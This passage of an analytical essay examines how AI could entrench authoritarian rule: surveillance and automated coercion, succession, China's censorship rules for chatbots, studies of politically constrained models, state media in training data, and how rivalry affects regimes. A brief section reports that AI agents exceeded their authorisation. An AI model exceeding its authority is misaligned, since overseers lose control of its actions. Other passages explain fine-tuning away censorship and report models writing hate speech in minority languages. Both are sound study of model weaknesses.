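| Russian draft register | Bans travel when a summons is entered; generates further bans after 20 days | Issue the summons, stop the man at the border, refuse the licence or loan, take him to barracks |
| Iranian app and cameras | Match a number plate to its owner and send the warning | Report women through the app, impound the car |
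| Chinese court blacklist | Refuse plane and train tickets | Add and remove names |
| Chinese patrol robots | Recognise and follow a wanted person | Decide who is wanted, make the arrest |

The people in the right-hand column could refuse, but they have less reason to than the men in Leipzig. A soldier facing a crowd knows what he is about to do, while a border guard who turns a man back does not send him to the front himself, and a bank clerk may never learn why the computer rejected a loan. Sania and colleagues found that weak compliance by the people operating AI systems can make human oversight meaningless. A government can therefore keep a person at every step and still meet very little resistance.

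These systems work best on things that already go through a computer, such as travel, loans and property. They are much less effective against a crowd gathered in a square. When Iranians protested across the country in January 2026, the government still relied on armed men. So far, automation has reduced the number of people needed to control individuals, and Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people afterwards. But no government has automated the suppression of crowds by force, which the forces in Leipzig declined to carry out.

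### Whether AI protects a ruler from his colleagues

Since insiders carried out about two-thirds of the removals in Svolik's count, a ruler might gain more from watching his generals than from watching his citizens. False alarms are also easier to handle in a smaller group. If software wrongly flagged 1% of 3,000 senior officials, investigators could examine all 30 cases closely.

A false alarm about a general is much more dangerous than one about a shopkeeper, however, because the general has troops. If he learns that the ruler suspects him, he may decide that a coup is safer than waiting for arrest. Senior officials can also leave their phones at home, and some will know how the monitoring works.

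The people who run a ruler's surveillance are also a threat. In 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot and killed the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, at dinner. In China, Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police and the courts, received a life sentence in 2015. Sun Lijun, a former deputy minister of public security, received a suspended death sentence in 2022, after the Party accused him of building a clique.

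Rulers have traditionally guarded against disloyal subordinates by having several agencies watch one another, but this splits up information, a problem that China's merged police databases are meant to solve. A single AI system would let the ruler see more, but it would also make its operators more dangerous to him. He could have it report only to him, but he would still have to rely on its engineers to tell him whether it did.

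China's military purges are a good test of how well a ruler with advanced surveillance knows his commanders. When Xi Jinping began his third term as Party leader in October 2022, six officers sat with him on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He dismissed one of them, the defence minister Li Shangfu, in 2023. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had run the army's political work. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, and Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, whose father had fought alongside Xi's. That left one officer on the commission with Xi, Zhang Shengmin, who is in charge of discipline.

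Xi had approved all of these men. If they were corrupt or disloyal, either his security services failed to warn him before he promoted them or he ignored their warnings. If they were neither, the same services failed to clear them. Xi may also have known about their corruption for years and used it when he wanted to remove them. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and there is no public evidence that AI played any part.

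Xi removed almost the entire high command and nobody is known to have moved against him, which fits Svolik's idea of an established autocracy. But a commission with two members can hardly reassure the ruler's other allies as the regular committees Svolik describes do. The purges probably made Xi safer while he lives but his succession more dangerous.

### Who inherits control

Xi has not named a successor. Naming one is risky for any dictator, because officials start shifting their loyalty to the heir, who may try to take power early. Without a named heir, several people may fight for power when the ruler dies.

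Automating the army would make this problem worse in one way, because control of it would pass to whoever held the digital keys. If an order to use force needed approval from four of seven keyholders, any four could stage a coup. Losing four would also freeze the system, so a purge as deep as the one in the Central Military Commission, which left two of seven members, would leave nobody able to give an order. The ruler could avoid this by keeping a master key that let him replace the others, but someone would have to inherit it when he died. Handing it over early would give his heir the means to remove him.

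Whoever controls a human security force can also threaten other leaders, but they have a better chance of stopping him than if he controlled an AI system. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues feared the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and had army officers help arrest him. This was possible because the army and the police were separate organisations whose members could choose a side. If one AI system had run both and Beria had controlled it, his colleagues would have had no other force to turn to.

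A ruler could also leave the system to an AI that kept following his goals, as 80,000 Hours imagines. That would require far more trust than relying on an AI that takes orders, because nobody could correct it.

### The AI has to obey

All of this assumes that the machines do what the ruler wants. In 2026 leading AI developers reported that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. A ruler who gave similar systems control of weapons would have to expect the same, and his engineers would have good reasons not to tell him.

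Failures in an automated army could also happen all at once. If a human army has a hundred units, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, on average five refuse and the ruler can use the other ninety-five. If all hundred units run copies of one model that has a 5% chance of refusing or misunderstanding the order, the whole army fails one time in twenty. Human refusals can spread too, as they did in Romania in 1989, but they usually spread from unit to unit, which gives a government some time to react. Using several different models would reduce the risk, but the ruler would have to trust another team of engineers for each additional model.

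A ruler with an automated state would depend on perhaps a few hundred people who could train, inspect and repair its AI, instead of on millions of soldiers and officials. This smaller group would be much easier to pay and watch, but each member would be much harder to replace and might be able to do things that a whole regiment could not.

A rival AI power makes this small group more dangerous to the ruler. It can offer the engineers jobs and citizenship, and its intelligence service has the expertise to tamper with a model so that it follows someone else's orders. The Chinese government already seems to worry about losing such people or their knowledge. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

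## Whether a ruling ideology can be built into AI models

A regime that used AI to teach children, advise officials or run its police would want the AI to follow its politics as well as its orders. China has required public chatbots to follow its politics since 2023. Its developers therefore train, filter and test their models to keep the answers within the Communist Party's political line.

### What the Chinese rules require

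China's central government set the basic rules in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires developers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment before launch, and its developer must file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

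MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the filing process in 2025, for a total of 748. The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which later listed 72 more for March and April. A company that builds an app on a model already on file only has to register the app with a local office. Of 201 models on file in Beijing, 109 are fine-tuned versions of other registered models, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*. One developer's political choices can therefore pass into many products.

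"Core socialist values" is too vague to test, so a national standard turns it into numerical requirements. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 kinds of risk (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Eight come under core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Most of the others, such as discrimination, privacy and copyright, are matters that a democracy might also regulate.

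| What the standard covers | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A source of training data | Unusable if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% acceptable when people check it, 98% when software does |
| Answers to risky questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
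| Questions the model must not refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |

A model must answer some questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore cannot comply by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether, and has to teach it acceptable answers.

The 90% threshold is less strict than it appears. The bank needs only 50 of its 2,000 questions to cover each of the eight core-values risks, so those risks could account for as little as a fifth of the total. In that case, a model that failed half of the core-values questions and passed everything else would still score 90%, although it would probably fail the separate refusal test. The score also applies to the model's output before any filtering. If 100 answers in 1,000 were unacceptable and a filter caught nine out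 of ten, users would see 10 of them.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But the regulator does check companies, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign from April to July 2025 during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive material. A similar campaign in 2026 had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

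### How developers constrain a model

A developer that wants a chatbot to follow the Party line on the killings in Beijing in June 1989 can start by using keywords, classifiers and spot checks to remove pages that describe them from the training data. A model trained without any account of an event cannot describe it accurately. But references to a famous event turn up in novels, biographies and foreign news, and removing every source that contains them would also remove a lot of useful text. The standard allows foreign data as long as developers combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

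The developer can then fine-tune the model on example questions with approved answers. This training adjusts the model's parameters to make the approved answers more likely. The model applies the pattern to similar questions, so the developer does not need an example for every wording. The standard requires at least one reviewer to approve each example used in this training.

Refusal training works the same way, except that the approved answer is an apology. It is hard to train a model to refuse only the intended questions. Pan's lost plans for the Great Wall may be an example. She and Xu suspect that the cause was a rock inscription praising Mao near that section of the wall.

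Filters are separate programs that check what the user types and what the model writes. They are easy to update and don't affect the model's abilities, though they can cut off a harmless conversation. The standard also calls for companies to suspend service to users who keep entering forbidden material.

| Step | Likely cost in capability | How someone with the weights could undo it |
|---|---|---|
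| Selecting data | Gaps in knowledge, which could extend well beyond politics | Train the model further on the missing text |
| Fine-tuning | False or evasive answers on political subjects | Fine-tune it again on frank answers |
| Refusal training | Refusals of some harmless questions | Fine-tune it again on examples that answer the question |
| Filters | None to the model itself | Run the model without them |

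Indirect evidence suggests that political constraints do little to weaken a model's general abilities. In 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Chinese models are now only months behind American ones, so political constraints can hardly be setting them back by years, and their developers' shortage of chips could account for much of the gap. The effect might be larger in fields such as law, history and public administration, where more of the useful material is sensitive.

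The constraints are weakest in open-weight models. The search company Perplexity used to offer subscribers a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship, as Ding mentions in ChinAI. DeepSeek could not prevent this because it had published the weights. The standard requires models that run on a user's own device to include keyword checks and keep safety logs, but this rule applies to companies that sell a service and does little about a copy somebody has downloaded and altered.

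Retraining may not remove all of a model's censorship. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing questions, but it cannot add facts missing from the original training data unless someone supplies them. A person in China who wanted the uncensored version of a large model would also need to find it, probably on a foreign website, and rent or own the expensive hardware to run it. Smaller models are much easier to run at home, but they contain less information.

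A Chinese ministry could also use Perplexity's method in reverse, by downloading an American open-weight model and training it to follow the Party line. Political content is fairly easy to add to a model or remove from it, so whether it lasts depends mainly on who holds the weights.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, and tested all but one of the nine models in both Chinese and English.

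When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Censorship can produce mistakes like this, but so can ordinary ignorance. BaiChuan, which refused most often, was among the least inaccurate of the Chinese models, perhaps because it declined questions it would have answered incorrectly.

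Pan and Xu tried to rule out innocent explanations. If censored Chinese training text were the only cause, the models should refuse much less often in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were generally more cautious or less capable, the gap should also have appeared on the 30 least sensitive questions, but there it was much smaller. ChatGLM refused least of the four, and the version tested dated from before the Interim Measures took effect.

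This makes regulation the most likely main cause, but Pan and Xu stress that they did not prove it. ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which may explain its openness just as well as its release date does. The sample is small and dated. Three of the four Chinese models are from 2023, and the list of questions is from June of that year. The results may also understate the censorship that ordinary users encounter. Pan and Xu connected directly to the models, but consumer apps can add filters, and in manual tests Pan and Xu saw entire conversations disappear.

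### State media in everyone's training data

A government can also influence models it does not regulate, by filling the internet with its own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). Eddie Yang, one of the two lead authors, also ran the Weibo censorship study.

The group collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of web pages that developers use to train language models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with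 matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere before it reached the dataset.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models for memorized text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed the phrases at substantially higher rates.

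To test how such text affects a model, the group used it to further train Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They then compared the retrained model's answers in Chinese with the original's and recorded which was more favourable to the Chinese government. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Llama 2 had originally been trained on little Chinese text, so a model trained on more of it would probably need more scripted articles to shift as much.

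The group also asked commercial American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and 75% of the time they picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. A comparison of 37 countries found a similar pattern. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government when asked in the local language. That result is only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may be more pro-China for reasons other than propaganda, but the Llama experiment makes propaganda a plausible part of the explanation.

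*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, published in 2025 in the privacy research journal *PoPETs*, also found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated. It used a classifier that could tell sanitised Chinese text from unsanitised text with 91% accuracy. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional.

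The Party therefore gets a little of its ideology into its rival's models without controlling them, at least for people who write in Chinese. The effect is much weaker than that of its own rules on Chinese models. GPT-4o leans towards Beijing when the question is in Chinese, but it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, so a Chinese reader who can reach it can still find out who Liu Xiaobo was. Foreign politics can also get into Chinese models, because their developers need foreign text and, if Anthropic's accusations of copying are right, some of them have trained on American models' answers too. The developers then have to suppress those politics. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of particular training material without damaging the model.

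### Hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian

The constraints also depend on language. Oliver Lopez, an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, tested how readily AI models would help enforce China's Ethnic Unity Law. He reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2026 that the models still wrote hate speech when he asked for it in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. The law, which took effect in mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and obliges internet companies to delete and report material that undermines that unity.

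The finding comes from a student's essay, not a peer-reviewed study, but anyone with access to the models could check it. It is plausible because a model can learn to write Kazakh from web text even if nearly all its refusal training is in Mandarin and English. The standard requires developers' test questions to cover every language a service supports. But a company that doesn't list Kazakh as a supported language could argue that it doesn't have to test in it, even if its model writes Kazakh quite well.

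These models' failure to block hate speech is odd, because the rules forbid it as clearly as they forbid separatism, and almost any developer would want to block it. If a model writes hate speech, the same gap may well let through political material about Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia, though Lopez's result does not establish that. The regime would then have the least control over what models write in languages spoken by some of the groups it most distrusts.

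The gap will probably narrow. Lopez found that the state has made progress in building the data AI needs to understand minority languages, but that this progress has not reached the commercial models people use. Better data would let developers train models to refuse requests in Kazakh, and would also help the police read Kazakh messages.

### What constrained models could do for permanence

A generation that learned history from constrained chatbots might never learn what the Party left out. Pan and Xu expect the harm to fall mainly on people who know little about politics. Well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, while less informed users want to learn something and get an apology or a falsehood instead. This censorship may also be harder to notice than a blocked page, because users still get a reply.

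Whether constrained models change their users' opinions is largely unknown. Waight and colleagues and Pan and Xu measured what models wrote, not its effect on readers. Perhaps the nearest evidence is a 2025 study that Pan and Xu cite, *Biased AI Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, in which Americans who talked to a politically slanted chatbot moved towards its views. Chinese users may react differently, since many know that the state controls what chatbots can discuss. A good test would randomly assign volunteers to a constrained model or a frank one for several months, then ask about their views in a way that protected the volunteers, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to allow it.

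Models for officials are a harder case for the regime, because it needs officials to know the truth. A model that avoids discussing the causes of protests cannot help a county leader prevent one, and it would add to the difficulty dictators already have in getting accurate information. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public, so a ministry could run a frank model internally, much as the Party already prints candid news reports that only officials may read. But many government systems seem likely to inherit the constraints on public models. Beijing's registered models include specialised ones for government affairs, education and security, and more than half of all the models on its list are adaptations of others. A ministry that wanted a frank model would need a separate version, and someone would have to decide which officials could be trusted with it.

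Courts already use AI. Lopez quotes the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's description of a Chinese system that compiles evidence for prosecutors and can recommend sentences. If such a system had learned to treat petitioners as troublemakers, it could apply that bias in thousands of cases without any official ordering it.

The Party line also changes, sometimes overnight. When the government abandoned zero-Covid in December 2022, state media stopped talking of a "people's war" and officials began stressing that the virus had weakened. A model trained that autumn would have gone on defending lockdowns. Its developer could have blocked the subject within hours by adding keywords to the filter, but making the model defend the new policy would have required retraining. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that major updates can also trigger security reviews. Such delays are awkward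 for a regime but seldom dangerous. Correcting a chatbot is easier than correcting a printed encyclopedia, which Soviet publishers had to do after Beria's fall in 1953, when they sent subscribers to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* pages on the Bering Sea to replace his entry.

The ease of correcting AI models is a problem for anyone who hopes they will preserve an ideology. China's tests check whether a model's answers are currently acceptable, and a model can pass them without any lasting commitment to socialism. To preserve a ruler's goals after his death, an AI would have to apply them to new situations and resist changes to them. No chatbot standard is designed to test for either of these.

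Constrained models could still make a change of direction less likely by shaping the views of officials who may later lead the country. But those officials would also be influenced by foreign travel, private conversation and their own experience of how the country works, which changed some minds in the Soviet Union despite decades of ideological schooling. If a reformer did reach the top, as Gorbachev did, he would inherit both the models and the regulator that sets their tests, and could order the developers to retrain them.

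## What rivalry and external threat have done to authoritarian regimes

A foreign rival can threaten an authoritarian regime with war, cut it off from money and technology, or make its political system look worse by comparison. Regimes have faced all three over the past century, and how they fared depended on the type of pressure and the type of regime.

### Regimes that grew out of revolutions

The best evidence that a threat can strengthen a regime comes from *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022). Of the 355 autocracies since 1900 that Levitsky and Way examined, twenty began with a violent revolution from below, in which the old state collapsed and the new rulers set out to remake society. These include the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran.

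About 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, against 19% of the others. If the risk was constant, revolutionary regimes had about a 1.1% chance of falling each year and the rest had about 5.4%. The gap remains after controls for income, growth, oil and type of regime. Among party-run regimes, revolutionary ones were less than half as likely as the others to collapse in a given year.

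Levitsky and Way trace this to the regime's early years. Most revolutionaries inherit a broken state and, where a cautious government would look for friends, they confiscate property, attack religion or try to spread the revolution abroad. This provokes a civil war or a foreign attack. Some of the governments are destroyed. The survivors usually emerge with leaders who see defection as treason, an army and police force that the party built itself, and few independent organisations left to oppose them. Cuba's army, for example, grew from 5,000 men to 300,000 under the threat of an American-backed invasion.

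The Soviet Union in June 1941 shows how much cohesion this can produce. Stalin had ignored warnings of a German attack, and within days of the invasion his armies were falling apart. He withdrew to his country house. By one account, he seemed to expect arrest when members of the Politburo came to see him, but they left him in charge. Four years earlier he had begun a purge that removed 90% of the top military commanders, but the army did not move against him then either. Only two of the twenty revolutionary regimes, Bolivia's and Guinea-Bissau's, fell to their own armies.

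Domestic threats can also strengthen authoritarian regimes. Slater's *Ordering Power* compares seven countries in Southeast Asia and argues that the strongest dictatorships there grew out of what he calls protection pacts. Business owners, officials and officers all accepted higher taxes and tighter control in return for protection from unrest that they thought an open political system could not contain. He rates Malaysia and Singapore highly on the strength of the state, the ruling party and the army, and both still had authoritarian governments when the book was published in 2010. He rates South Vietnam low on all three, although it faced a far more dangerous enemy, and it collapsed in 1975.

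Slater notes that foreign powers intervened throughout Southeast Asia during the Cold War, so intervention alone cannot explain why the results differed so much. Seven countries are a small sample, but South Vietnam shows that a powerful enemy does not always unite an elite.

### The regimes that threats destroyed

Anyone who studies long-lived regimes that faced powerful enemies will find them tough, because the fragile ones have already fallen. Suppose there are 50 strong regimes, each with a 1% risk of falling every year, and 50 weak ones, each with a 5% risk. The average risk is 3%. Wars then destroy 5 of the strong regimes and 30 of the weak ones. The average risk among the 65 survivors is about 2.2%, even though the wars made no regime stronger.

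To check whether they had missed revolutionary governments that fell quickly, Levitsky and Way looked through 219 autocratic leaders who held power for less than a year. They found two such governments, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919. Their survival estimate probably leaves these two out. Counting all twenty regimes on their list, seven fell within thirty years, for a survival rate of 65% instead of 71%. That is still far above 19%, so early collapses do not explain the gap.

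The early collapses matter for judging how a threat affects a regime at the time. Seventeen of the twenty regimes took the radical path that provokes enemies, and military defeat destroyed four of them: those in Finland and Hungary, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and the Taliban government of 1996–2001. All four ruled small, exposed countries. So before the fighting began, a radical regime had roughly a one in four chance of collapsing early.

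The other three regimes, in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, backed away from their most provocative policies and faced weaker enemies. They then suffered more coups and splits. This comparison is the best evidence that fighting helped strengthen regimes, but it rests on three cases, and those regimes differed in other ways, such as their leaders' lack of a shared ideology. Committed believers may both pick more fights and stick together better, so some of the cohesion that Levitsky and Way attribute to war may have existed beforehand. Levitsky and Way acknowledge that a study of this kind cannot rule out every alternative explanation.

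### Losing a war

Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, during a deep recession, and large crowds cheered in Buenos Aires. British forces retook the islands in June. The president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days, and Argentines elected a civilian government in October 1983. Greece's military rulers fell even faster in July 1974, after a coup they had backed in Cyprus led to a Turkish invasion of the island.

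In both countries the threat briefly united people, but defeat then ended the regime without a foreign army coming near the capital. Svolik's 5% for foreign intervention therefore excludes such cases. They also fit Geddes's account of military rule, since humiliated officers can return to barracks and keep their careers. Levitsky and Way add that trade unions helped to undermine Argentina's dictatorship. A revolutionary regime would probably have crushed the unions or taken them over years earlier.

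Defeat in war is much less likely to remove a ruler whose supporters have no good alternative to him. Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991, faced uprisings across much of Iraq, and stayed in power until American troops removed him twelve years later. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued in 2010 that a dictator's hold on office depends more on how a war turns out than an elected leader's does, and that dictators fare worse after losing office. A dictator who loses a war therefore has a strong reason to cling to power.

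### Cutting off money and technology

Sanctions are hard to study because governments do not impose them at random. They may target regimes that already look shaky, or stubborn ones that ignored a warning. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tried to correct for this in a study of authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997. They found that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power, including through coups, but had little effect on leaders of single-party and military regimes.

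One explanation for why sanctions threaten personalist rulers more than ruling parties is how each raises money. A personalist ruler often pays his supporters out of foreign aid or export earnings, so sanctions reduce what he can give the people who could overthrow him. A ruling party has a tax system and a bureaucracy, so it can raise more at home and shift spending towards its supporters and the police.

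Cuba fits this well. The American embargo was already three decades old when the Soviet Union collapsed and its subsidies stopped. The economy shrank by about a third, yet nobody in the Communist Party leadership defected. North Korea fits less neatly. It is not on Levitsky and Way's list, presumably because the Soviet army installed its government after 1945, but it has survived sanctions, isolation and a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Rule by one family should make it vulnerable, but a party and an enormous army support the family. Chinese trade and aid have also helped the regime survive a great deal.

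A combination of pressures can do more. In the 1980s the United States embargoed trade with Nicaragua's revolutionary government and armed the rebels fighting it. The government had let the Catholic Church remain an independent force and had allowed people to vote. It largely won the war, but lost an election in 1990.

Russia under Vladimir Putin's personalist rule is the largest recent test. Since 2022, Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of its reserves and cut off much of its trade. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries seized a military headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow before turning back the same day. Few soldiers tried to stop them, but no senior commander joined them. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. The mutiny grew out of a quarrel over how generals were running the war, so it is better evidence of the strain of fighting than of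 the effect of sanctions.

Putin's government was still tightening its draft system in 2026. Russia had kept selling oil to China and India, and Chinese companies supplied many of the goods that Western companies no longer would. Cuba had relied on the Soviet Union in much the same way. In a world with two powers, economic restrictions imposed by one are therefore weaker against any regime the other is willing to supply.

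### How Chinese citizens react to American criticism

The Chinese Communist Party often publicizes a rival's criticism, which it would have reason to censor if such criticism turned people against their government. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011 and found that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had reported 228 of them, or about 17%.

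The newspaper was selective about which foreign pressure it reported. It was roughly twice as likely to report pressure from the United States as pressure from other Western countries, even after allowing for how prominent the story was abroad, and it reported hardly any non-Western criticism. For example, it did not report that Turkish ministers had called the 2009 crackdown in Xinjiang genocide. In the four weeks after a clash between China and the United States, its coverage of American criticism rose to about five times the usual level. It almost never reported pressure that revealed specific abuses.

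Gruffydd-Jones then tested how such reports affect readers. In February 2016 he randomly divided 1,200 Chinese internet users into three groups. One read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China, another read the same words attributed to the African Union, and a control group read nothing. He asked all three groups afterwards whether women's rights in China were good enough.

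| What people read | Complaints about women's rights, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Criticism from the United States | Down about 6.6 percentage points |
| The same criticism from the African Union | No change |
| American criticism, plus a sentence blaming the government and not the Chinese people | No change |

People who had read the American criticism were also about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for better women's rights. The reaction was strongest among people with the most national pride. The last row of the table is the most useful for a rival government, because it shows that a single sentence removed the backlash. But the Party decides what its newspapers print, so it can leave that sentence out.

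An online experiment measures what people say a minute after reading something, and women's rights are a fairly safe subject in China. *Hostile Forces* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2022) studies a real event on a more sensitive subject. Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama on 16 July 2011, at a day's notice, while a polling firm happened to be interviewing people across China about democracy. Chinese papers attacked the meeting the next morning. The book compares people interviewed in the five days before that with people interviewed in the five days after, 1,539 in all.

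On a scale of 1 to 10, people rated how democratic China was at an average of 6.64 before the news and 7.2 after it. Among those who said they preferred democracy, the share who thought China undemocratic fell from about 9.8% to 5%. Ratings of Japan and India did not change. Gruffydd-Jones repeated the comparison for twenty other dates in July and found the largest effect on the day of the news.

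The rise in the Party's standing after the meeting was gone within about five days. The Party can use a rival to improve its standing only while a quarrel is prominent in the news, so it would need frequent quarrels to keep the gain. Support for democracy as a system also rose after the meeting, from 81.5% to 88.6%, which the Party is unlikely to have wanted. These studies cover ordinary citizens, but most dictators lose power to other members of their regime.

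### What happens when a great power wins

A democratic rival may affect authoritarian regimes more by shaping the international order than by what it says. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, studied sovereign states from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, controlling for fixed differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. Richer countries were more likely to become democratic, but how rich they had to be depended on the international order. Between 1850 and 1940, about half of countries with incomes above $3,500 a head (in 1996 dollars) were democracies. After 1945, democracies were a majority only among countries with incomes above $5,500.

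Boix attributes the difference to how great powers treat their clients. Each supports the local faction that will stay loyal, whatever its politics. The proportion of democracies is highest when democratic powers dominate the world, as they did after the Cold War, and lowest when authoritarian powers do. Few dictatorships became democracies during the Cold War, when each side had a great power. Of 70 countries that were not democratic in 1960, 54 were under authoritarian rule in 1990, and five of the other 16 changed only when Soviet power collapsed.

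Only 19% of non-revolutionary autocracies lasted thirty years. But 77% of the 70 countries involved were still authoritarian after thirty years, because another autocracy usually replaced the one that fell.

In *Democratization During the Third Wave* (2016), Haggard and Kaufman argue that military and one-party dictatorships used the Cold War rivalry between the great powers to get support, and that some fell once the rivalry ended and neither side needed them. Seva Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that abrupt shifts in power among leading states also explain the twentieth century's waves of fascism and communism. In this account, the rising power's system spreads to other countries. Gunitsky argues in a working paper that part or all of these gains are usually lost afterwards.

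This research is mainly about smaller states, whereas China would be one of the two powers. It suggests that a long, even contest over AI would help dictators in third countries, who could play one side against the other. It also suggests that the biggest gains for democracy come when an authoritarian power collapses, but it doesn't explain what makes one collapse.

### The Soviet Union and Iran

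The Soviet Union, the only authoritarian superpower to have fallen, fell without a war. Levitsky and Way think the strengths a regime gets from revolution fade as threats recede and the founders die, starting with elite unity. Later officers have less experience of violence and are less willing to fire on crowds. They cite an unpublished study which found that Soviet forces used much less violence against protests from the mid-1960s, after the founding generation of leaders had gone. By the late 1980s, the leadership had trouble getting its forces to act at all.

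The timing counts against the idea that the Soviet regime fell simply because the threat from its rival had faded. Relations with the United States were dreadful in 1983, when new American missiles were arriving in Europe, yet less than two years later the Party chose a reformer, Gorbachev, as its leader. His reforms then had the unintended effect, as George Anderson writes in a review of the book, of "knocking the props out from under the party". Caplan's argument that officials lose faith when they compare their country with a more successful rival explains the wish to reform better than Levitsky and Way's argument does, but theirs better explains why nobody stopped the collapse once it had begun.

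Iran was already under heavy sanctions in June 2025, when Israel killed many of its senior commanders and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. There was no uprising during the attacks, but protests over the collapsing currency began at the end of December and grew into nationwide unrest in January 2026. If the attacks rallied people behind the government, the effect lasted about half a year.

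Iran's response to protesters in January fits badly with the idea that revolutionary regimes become less willing to commit mass killings as they age. The Islamic Republic was almost 47 years old and its founder was long dead, yet its forces killed protesters in large numbers. Levitsky and Way do say that this change is slower where a foreign threat persists, as it has in Iran. The leadership's use of foreign militias could also mean that it did not fully trust its own forces.

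Taken together, the studies and cases support a rough pattern:

| Pressure | Regimes it has tended to weaken | Regimes that have tended to withstand it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of war | Small, exposed states; military governments that lose | Large revolutionary regimes |
| Economic denial | Personalist rulers who need foreign money to pay supporters | Ruling parties with a tax system; regimes with a powerful patron |
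| Ideological competition | Clients of a declining power; old regimes whose officials no longer believe | Regimes that control what people hear about the rival |

### What this implies for China

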